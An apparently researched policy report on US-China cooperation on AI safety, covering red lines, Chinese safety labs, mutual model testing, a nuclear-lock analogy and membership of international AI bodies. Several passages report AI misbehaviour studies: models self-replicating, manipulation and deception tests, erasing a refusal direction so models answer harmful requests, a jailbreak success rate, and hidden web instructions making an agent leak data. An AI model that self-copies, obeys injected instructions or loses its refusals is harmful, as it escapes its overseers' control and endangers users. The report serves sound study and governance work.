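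Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Geoffrey Hinton, who has both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Venice scientists also suggested that countries could enforce global standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance, according to the text printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

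The Beijing red lines are the most specific of these requests, and a laboratory can test for some of them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai connected two freely available models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told each model to copy itself. Llama succeeded in half of its trials and Qwen in nine out of ten. The researchers said in their paper's title that AI had passed the "self-replicating red line". That claim is debatable under the Beijing wording, because the researchers asked for the copies but did not help make them. Most diplomatic texts on AI cannot be checked against measured results in this way.

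The signatures do not bind either state. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's aims for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, so a professor in Beijing may sincerely support a rule that the government will not adopt. American signatories have no more power over their own government.

Scientists also agreed on a list of research topics in April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides safety research into three kinds of work: building systems that people can trust, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Its organisers included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and the American physicist Max Tegmark. They pointed out that rivals have a common interest in some of this research. But the document sets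 no tasks, budgets or deadlines, so two countries could follow it without exchanging any results.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments requested this regular review of the evidence at a summit in Britain in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, while the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. The report lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that studies AI safety, among its contributors. The United States and China both took part in the first edition in 2024. In 2026 China backed the report and the United States declined to, according to the newsletter Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

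Chinese policy advisers have made use of this literature review, although backing one requires little commitment. Just before Trump's visit in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it in an essay to argue that managing the risks of AI had become a global issue. In the essay, summarized in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), the think tank warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. In 2024, Chinese officials in Geneva had reportedly dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic.

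### Who does safety research in China

China had a sizeable group of safety researchers by 2024. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months, and 11 research groups produced a large share of them. The topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether they seek power.

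The most prominent laboratory is the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 its researchers published an assessment of some 20 Chinese and Western models. The tests covered help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, self-copying, and uncontrolled AI research. For each danger the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and none crossed it for cyberattacks. For most models, the researchers could not rule out that they had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

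In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark remarked on how closely these concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which publishes tests of the same kind. The resemblance matters for cooperation because teams that already test for the same dangers can compare methods without first arguing about what *anquan* means.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's official counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a self-described counterpart, a caution explained by its Chinese name, which translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That name puts development before safety and does not call the body an institute. Existing universities and laboratories do the association's research, and foreign governments can invite it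 as a single Chinese representative. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at the World AI Conference in July 2025 the association hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Much of the routine testing happens at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry. Chinese companies register their models for its safety evaluations, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In a separate report, also covered there, the think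 tank acknowledged that people might lose control of a future, more general AI, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. An American laboratory that wanted help with preventing loss of control would have found the Shanghai researchers more interested than the ministry's.

University groups do much of the basic research. In 2025 a team at Peking University won a best paper award at ACL, the leading conference on language technology, for evidence that a model trained to behave well tends to slide back towards its earlier behaviour when developers train it further on other data, and that larger models slide back faster. If this holds for frontier models, it affects every company that lets customers adapt a model, wherever the company is based. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers work that other Chinese groups published in late 2025 on AI models for designing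 proteins safely.

In 2026 the emphasis moved to agents. OpenClaw, an AI agent popular with Chinese users, alarmed the authorities that spring. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data, and the Ministry of State Security issued guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A Chinese report on agents then proposed eight new standards on subjects such as security testing and how agents work together. It also includes measures to limit how far an agent may act alone and to let people intervene. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, these two measures suggest some concern about losing human control, though the report is mostly about data leaks and system failures.

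China Media Project is wary of this record and of Concordia AI's part in publicising it. It asks readers to judge Chinese promises by its standard of "observable safety failures". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, reported one such failure in September 2025. It found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers worked for a rival government, but others can repeat the test because DeepSeek publishes its models.

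Concordia AI has also published unflattering measurements of its own, which suggests it does not exist only to praise Chinese AI. Its *AI Safety in China* posts include a May 2026 report that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and an August report that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

### Testing each other's models

American and British government testers jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. A network of AI safety institutes, of which China was not a founding member, has also run joint tests with shared software. There is no public sign of a comparable American-Chinese test. Each side tests the other's models on its own, as the Shanghai researchers did in July 2025 and the American testers did in September.

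American and Chinese testers don't have equal access to each other's models. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) of many of their best models, so American testers can run the models on their own machines and examine their inner workings. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret, so Chinese testers can only send questions to the finished product and read the answers. A fair exchange of tests would have to make up for this difference, perhaps by giving Chinese testers an early look at how American companies test.

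Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new group on safety standards, has proposed that countries recognise each other's test results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every market. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" in May 2026 and recommended narrower work, such as technical exchanges on evaluating safety, dialogue on terminology, and exercises in which both sides rehearse responding to the same AI emergency.

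Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging methods for evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses, but said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States wrote alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. Cai and Xiao do not speak for their government, though Concordia AI notes that such experts help shape the debate in Beijing.

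In November 2026, Scott Bessent expressed hope of exchanging best practices for testing, which is close to what Xiao proposed, so both sides have now named much the same starting point. Each would need an institution to carry out the exchange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". The United States has a single government testing body, while China spreads the work among CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. Neither government has announced which institutions would be counterparts.

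Joint work on a frontier model is much less likely. The specialists who spoke to VOA did not expect the two governments even to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

The nearest precedent is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He invented residual networks, which add shortcuts between the layers of a neural network so that engineers can train much deeper ones. Developers around the world adopted the method. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. An American who regards AI as a contest could argue that the laboratory helped China, and a Chinese observer could point out that American companies built products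 on its research.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The US government faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American engineers began fitting some of them with permissive action links, locks that prevent detonation until someone enters the right code. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer with a working weapon could start a war that neither government wanted.

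*Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines what followed. American officials passed on the basic idea, partly by talking about it openly. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962. Bucknall and colleagues explain that officials could do this because early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

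In the early 1990s, China asked the United States for help developing locks for its nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons. Thirty years earlier, engineers could add a lock to an existing weapon, but later locks were part of the warhead's inner workings, so it was hard to explain the lock without explaining the weapon. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did hold exchanges on arms control and the security of nuclear materials in the 1990s, but these ended after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs.

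Ding concludes that much depends on the technology. A government can give away a simple idea and leave the other side to work out the rest, but a complex technology requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, which they can only do if their governments trust each other. Washington's weaker motive to help China probably mattered as well. The Soviet Union had thousands of weapons, some ready to fire, while China had a few hundred and generally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so Washington had less to fear from an unlocked Chinese weapon.

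Like the early locks on nuclear weapons, many AI safety methods are easy to share, since a short paper and some code are enough. Others depend on detailed knowledge of a particular model, so a company could not explain them without revealing details of that model.

### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide what rivals can share. They ask whether cooperation on a topic would carry any of four risks:

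- It could raise the capability of AI everywhere, including dangerous capabilities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then apply these questions to four areas of research. *Verification* means methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* is the shared software and computing equipment that researchers need, and *evaluation* is testing what models can do and how safely they behave.

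Some researchers judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Research on verification mostly concerns facts that one side already knows about its own systems, so it need not make any model more capable. It can expose secrets, however, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its security works. A partner could also build in a flaw that later helps it cheat. The researchers suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Protocols carry even less risk because they mostly record what both sides know.

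Infrastructure and evaluation are harder to cooperate on. Researchers can use a shared computing cluster for safety experiments or to build something dangerous. Evaluators develop techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and these can improve the model as well as measure it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which developers have since built into some products.

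The method assesses the risks of cooperating but not the benefits, a large gap that the researchers acknowledge. Protocols may do well in their analysis partly because they change little. If two governments only write down what both already know, they will not endanger each other, but they may not make anyone safer.

The list of authors also limits the paper. None of the 22 lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings. They therefore have little to say about what a Chinese official would fear. That official might worry less about losing a lead than about the concern Cai described, joining a testing system whose rules Americans had written.

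### Four projects

An area is also too broad to approve or reject as a whole, since the risk depends on what exactly the two sides exchange. Four specific projects give the method a harder test:

| Project | Raises capability everywhere? | Helps the rival more? | Exposes secrets? | Chance to do harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability tool | Somewhat | Probably not | No, if each side runs it on its own models | Yes, against models with published weights |
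| Training method that makes models safer and more useful | Yes | Yes, if only one side has it | Only before publication | Little |
| Test for biological-weapon knowledge | Little | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, if the questions leak |
| Standard for protecting weights | No | Little | Little, if it omits details of real sites | Somewhat, through a hidden flaw |

Interpretability tools help researchers see which patterns inside a model produce its behaviour. Interpretability comes closest to what Bucknall and colleagues call infrastructure, though they do not cover it. The tools are mostly code, so both sides can inspect them for back doors. The danger is that anyone who finds the mechanism behind a safeguard can also remove the safeguard.

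By 2024, researchers outside China could already examine Chinese models with published weights closely, without any agreement between governments. That year, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models with published weights, including Chinese ones from Alibaba and 01.AI. A model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers, and they found that one pattern in those numbers largely determined whether the model would refuse. When they erased the pattern, models that had refused harmful requests began to answer them.

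An interpretability tool works only for someone who has the model's weights. Sharing such a tool therefore adds little risk for the secret models of American companies, and more for models with published weights, where Chinese companies are strong. The United States could share these tools at low risk to itself. Sharing records of what happens inside a company's secret models would be much less sensible, because a rival could use them to build an imitation.

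**A training method that makes models both safer and more useful** is the hardest of the four to classify. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they then adjust the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This is hard to classify because it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

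A team at Peking University published a variant called Safe RLHF in 2023. The team asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and trained one model to predict a reward *R* for help and another to predict a cost *C* for harm. The chatbot then learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit *d*. In practice the training maximises

*R* − λ(*C* − *d*)

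where λ is a price on harm. It rises whenever the chatbot exceeds the limit and falls when the chatbot is within it.

Suppose the limit on harm is 0, and the chatbot can give a detailed answer that scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, or a cautious one that scores 5 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. Each answer's total is its helpfulness score minus its harm score multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0.5, the detailed answer wins by 6.5 to 5. At a weight of 2, its total falls to 2 and the cautious answer wins. Training balances help against harm by adjusting the weight. But a developer who does not care about harm can set the weight to zero and keep everything in the method that makes the chatbot more helpful.

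This project fails one test for joint research, because its method raises capability everywhere. Whether it helps the rival more depends on who already has the method. Political scientists call this concern relative gains, meaning what one side gains compared with the other. Once the Peking team had published its work, American companies could use it too, and those with more computing power could apply it to larger models. A company that had discovered such a method and kept it secret would lose an advantage by sharing it. Governments should probably leave these methods to ordinary scientific publication, since a formal programme would mean asking companies to give up what they compete on.

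A test for biological-weapon knowledge measures whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Both countries want to prevent this, and both belong to the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. But a good test consists of questions about the steps experts find difficult, together with the correct answers, so a leaked copy would be a guide for terrorists. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise score also helps anyone trying to build a dangerous model by showing whether they are making progress.

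The two governments could compare the results of their safety tests without sharing the test questions. Each would run its own secret test on the same model, one whose weights anyone can download, and report whether the model passed. If the Americans found it dangerous and the Chinese found it harmless, both would learn that their tests or their thresholds differ. They could do this with existing models, and neither would have to give the other access to a secret one.

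However, a government could misreport its result, for instance to protect a successful national company. A disagreement would also be hard to resolve unless somebody revealed at least a few questions. Early experiments suggest that testers can keep the questions private by running the evaluation in a secure computing environment, which might help. But specialists would probably still need to discuss some sensitive details face to face, as with the later nuclear locks.

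Methods for protecting model weights are the closest parallel to the early nuclear locks, because they keep a dangerous system from people who should not have it. Bucknall and colleagues include standards for protecting weights among the protocols that rivals might write together. Cryptographers design their systems to stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about them except the key, and countries already write cryptographic standards together while keeping their own equipment secret. A shared standard for weights could work in the same way, with each country keeping private the layout of its data centres, the vetting of their staff and their known weaknesses.

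Each government has a reason to hesitate, however. The United States wants China to keep powerful models away from criminals, and after the Beijing summit in May 2026 Bessent said the coming talks aimed to stop such models from spreading to "non-state actors". But American spies might prefer Chinese laboratories to be badly protected, and Chinese spies surely feel the same about American ones. The Soviet case was easier because locks on Soviet weapons did not protect anything the United States had hoped to steal.

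Another difficulty is that securing a model's weights against theft does not help if the developer publishes them. Some Chinese developers are becoming more careful, and Concordia AI's briefs from September 2026 cover a staged release of GLM-5.3. But published weights cannot be recalled, so for open models the two countries would have to agree on what to test before publication.

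## Chinese membership of Western and international AI bodies

The best-known Chinese membership of a Western or international AI body was Baidu's in the Partnership on AI, which lasted less than two years. Members of such a body have to keep taking part, unlike two laboratories that compare their tests once, and the other members notice when one stops.

### What Baidu joined

The Partnership on AI asked little of its members. Under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, a company applies, the board approves it, and the company then makes a charitable contribution every year. Half of the directors come from companies and half from non-profit organisations. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each held one of the first company seats, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind shared another. Directors approve the general strategy but cannot dictate a project's findings, so an ordinary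 partner like Baidu gave up less influence by not having a seat than it might seem.

Members also declare that they "endeavor to uphold" the Partnership on AI's eight *Tenets*. Most, such as seeking to benefit as many people as possible, are easy to accept. The hardest to accept is a promise to oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. This could have embarrassed Baidu, because the Chinese government was using facial recognition to watch crowds, and American members that sold technology to armies. But the tenets have no legal force and set no penalty for ignoring them.

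Dai reported in *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* that the Partnership on AI, which then had more than 70 members, announced Baidu's admission on 16 October 2018. Baidu's AI specialists were to join its working groups. The Partnership already had three groups, on labour and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fairness, transparency and accountability. The safety group suited Baidu best, because the company was developing self-driving cars and had published a safety report on them that July. Baidu's president, Zhang Ya-Qin, said that safety should not be an afterthought. The Partnership called the admission the start of its "entrance into China" and promised to add more Chinese members.

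Baidu was the first Chinese company in the Partnership, but the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) had joined earlier. Press reports disagreed about which Hong Kong university was already a member, though HKUST had described itself as the Partnership's only Chinese member about a year before Baidu joined. Its representative, Pascale Fung, had proposed an Asian alliance for ethical AI at a meeting in Berlin, arguing that practical guidelines had to suit each country's culture and history.

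There is little public evidence of what Baidu did as a member. The announcement promised contributions to research projects but did not name a project or a person. When Baidu left, Wired printed statements from both sides, and neither mentioned a report, tool or guideline that the company had helped to produce. Its staff may have contributed usefully to discussions that left no public record.

### Why Baidu left

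*Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, Wired, 18 June 2020) reported that Baidu had left the Partnership on AI. Baidu cited the cost of membership and its recent financial difficulties. It said it was discussing renewal, and the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said Baidu hoped to return in 2021.

The membership fee was small for Baidu. The Partnership would not disclose it, but it had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 company members. Even if those companies had supplied all of that revenue, they would have paid an average of about $350,000 each. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, or roughly $350,000 every 12 minutes.

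Cost may still have played a part. In early 2019 Baidu reported its first quarterly loss since going public in 2005, and the pandemic then hurt its advertising business. A company looking for savings may well start with a foreign membership whose benefits are hard to identify. Zhang, who had spoken for Baidu when it joined, also retired from the company in 2019. He later moved to Tsinghua University and helped to organise the Singapore Consensus on safety research, so he remained interested in such work after Baidu's membership ended.

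Outside experts suggested that politics played a part. Washington had tightened trade restrictions on several Chinese AI companies, accusing them of supplying technology for state surveillance. Baidu was not one of them, but Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Knight that after Baidu joined the Partnership "the whole issue of China and AI became a hot potato". No other Chinese company had joined since.

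The two explanations are compatible, since a membership that brings trouble is worth less at any price. But money alone does not explain why Baidu stayed away. The Partnership on AI had paused enquiries from new partners until early 2021, according to its *Membership*. By then Baidu had reported a profit of 22.5 billion yuan for 2020 and could easily have paid. It was not on the 2025 list of partners.

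In CSET's terms, the yearly fee was an installment cost because Baidu had to keep paying it to remain a member. But the fee was low enough that an insincere company could have paid it for decades, so joining was weak evidence of Baidu's motives, and leaving doesn't prove hostility. Baidu also acted on its own behalf, and its membership did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

### Who has joined since

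*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* stated that Baidu's exit left the Partnership on AI without a Chinese presence. This overlooked the Hong Kong university, whose Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research was still a partner in 2025, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The report also lists the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, which an American think tank and a Chinese university founded together in Beijing.

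At least one organisation from mainland China, Concordia AI, has joined the Partnership on AI since Baidu left. Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, was among ten new partners announced on 7 October 2025, when the Partnership had more than 140 partners in 17 countries. Its founder, Brian Tse, had previously been a senior adviser to the Partnership, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Concordia AI brings knowledge of Chinese safety research, but it does not build frontier models. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are not on the Partnership's 2025 list, nor is any other mainland company.

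### Joining, signing and attending

Reports that China has "taken part" in an international body can mean at least three things. A member has continuing rights and duties, usually including a vote or a fee. A signatory endorses one text and may never do anything more. An observer or guest can listen and often speak, but has promised nothing. Baidu was a member of the Partnership on AI. At the AI summits governments have held since 2023, China has sometimes been a signatory and sometimes only a guest.

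The first AI Safety Summit was at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they should study the risks together. The declaration did not oblige anyone to test a model or stop building one. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, discussed testing models before release.

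China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. The 27 countries that signed and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping terrorists to make chemical weapons or evading human oversight. Chinese experts went further than their government. In a speech that Concordia AI published as its account of the summit, Tse called for international red lines in safety testing and for agreed countermeasures.

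The two countries' positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China and some 60 others signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did more than 80 others, but it was voluntary and very general.

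China and the United States have both signed two of the four texts, those from Bletchley and New Delhi. As at the summits on military AI, vague texts were the easiest for both to accept. But vagueness did not guarantee agreement, since the United States objected to the Paris statement, which was also vague.

### Companies, institutes and standards

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, was the only Chinese company among them, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. Each company promised that, before the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework that stated the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

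This was a firm commitment with a deadline that anyone could check. None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework when the Paris summit opened. Some other companies, including France's Mistral, also missed the deadline. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a safety pledge at home in December 2024, which suggests that Chinese firms find it easier to make such promises to a Chinese body, perhaps because they care most about what their own regulators think.

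The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for research on the safety of frontier models, has never had a Chinese member. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. A Chinese applicant would have to persuade direct competitors to admit it. Ng and Chan report that several American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of extracting technology from their models, an accusation Beijing calls groundless.

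But Chinese companies do join American bodies when membership helps their business. Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon are top-tier members of the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after software that many researchers use to build AI models. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* reports that top-tier members get a seat on the governing board and another on the technical council. A chip designer gains customers if the software runs well on its chips. The Partnership on AI offered Baidu no comparable benefit.

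In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to cooperate on testing AI. China was not invited to be a founding member, and it had no single institute to send at the time, since its own association of safety laboratories started three months later. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and added references to measurement and evaluation. The change might make it easier for China to cooperate with the network, since comparing measurements requires less agreement about values.

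China is less likely to join the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies. It is not a member, but in 2019 it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which the G20 had taken from the OECD's. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. Its founders based it on their "shared democratic values", in the words of the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. That basis makes Chinese membership very unlikely, as the founders presumably knew.

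Cooperation has gone furthest in SC 42, a committee that writes AI standards for two international organisations, the ISO and the IEC. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei. The United States and China are both voting members and have kept working together on the committee despite some trouble over American sanctions rules.

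Each participating country has one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a draft. Neither the United States nor China can block one alone, although either could in Geneva.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. China adopted it as a national standard in 2024. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, which is partly why countries can agree on it. Still, auditors in China and the United States can now check companies against the same document, which no AI summit has made possible.

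| Body or text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership on AI | Companies founded it | Baidu from 2018 to 2020; Hong Kong's HKUST and Concordia AI in 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Most leading developers | Zhipu AI, later 01.AI and MiniMax |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
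| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| Frontier Model Forum | All the members named above | No company |
| OECD and GPAI | Member of both | Member of neither |
| SC 42 standards committee | Votes, runs the secretariat | Votes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Invited, not a member | Founder and host |

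### China's own plan

By 2025 China was also inviting others into its own arrangements. Premier Li Qiang opened that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China published its *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). The plan describes AI as a possible "international public good". Its 13 points are mostly about development, including computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for a system of risk testing, the sharing of information about threats, and ways to respond to emergencies.

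These ideas resemble what American officials later suggested for the bilateral talks, but the plan assigns no tasks to particular countries and sets no deadlines. It is more specific than Xi's 2018 letter, because it at least makes clear which mechanisms China has in mind.

The Trump administration had published its own AI plan three days earlier. It proposed exporting American AI systems to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G20. It objected that some of these bodies favoured burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape surveillance standards. Both governments wanted to spread their own technology and ideas about rules, but the American plan was more open about the rivalry.

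### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the 2025 conference, Li also proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and Vladimir Putin backed it in February 2026. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Some reports suggest 30 by saying that 29 countries signed "with China", but RIA Novosti's list of signatories has 29 in total.

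Eight more followed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the 37 members:

- **Asia:** China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Oman, Iran, Vietnam and Brunei.
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo.
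- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica.
- **Europe:** Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

By November there were 38 signatories. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the signatories account for nearly half of the world's land and people, though two-fifths is closer for population. *Waico* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union had signed. Apart from China, few of the signatories develop advanced models.

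WAICO has a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. According to SESEC, WAICO's three priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. According to a notice on the Kazakh site Zakon.kz, WAICO covers only civilian AI, so autonomous weapons are outside its remit.

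WAICO's work on technical standards has drawn less notice than some of its other functions, but it may matter most. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, members are to make their standards more consistent and their systems more compatible. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and 30 countries are to get access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, as Ng and Chan report. A ministry that trains its engineers on Chinese systems and buys Chinese equipment will tend to adopt Chinese standards, even if nobody requires it to. SESEC leaves open whether this will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards by default.

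American technology also spread this way, and poorer countries can benefit from a second supplier. The weather system could save lives whatever China's motives are. But compatible software in 38 countries will not by itself produce common safety rules.

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. At the members' first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, an idea some other members liked. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* says an Iranian diplomat also condemned the United States and Israel at the meeting for their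 military use of AI in their war against Iran. WAICO is no longer just a proposal, but so far it has only gathered signatures and held a meeting.

In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on China and the United States to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). In November, just before Trump travelled to Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, writing in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). There is no public sign that Washington will accept.

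China has also invited the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that Washington launched in late 2025 to secure supply chains for AI and chips. Its other members include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and India. George Chen, a consultant who attended the Shanghai conference, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. The comparison is imperfect because Pax Silica is about who may supply chips and WAICO is mostly about who gets help with AI, so a country could reasonably want to join both.

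### The United Nations

WAICO's agreement repeats the preference for the UN that Chinese officials expressed in their 2024 talks with the Americans. In July 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that China would consult other countries at the UN on major AI questions, according to China Daily (2026). The preference is principled, and it also suits China, because every state has one vote in the General Assembly and most are developing countries that China courts.

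In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed and China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to use AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution was binding, and both passed without a vote.

In August 2025 the Assembly went further and created two bodies. A scientific panel of 40 experts, serving as individuals, is to review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China supported both bodies. A month later White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

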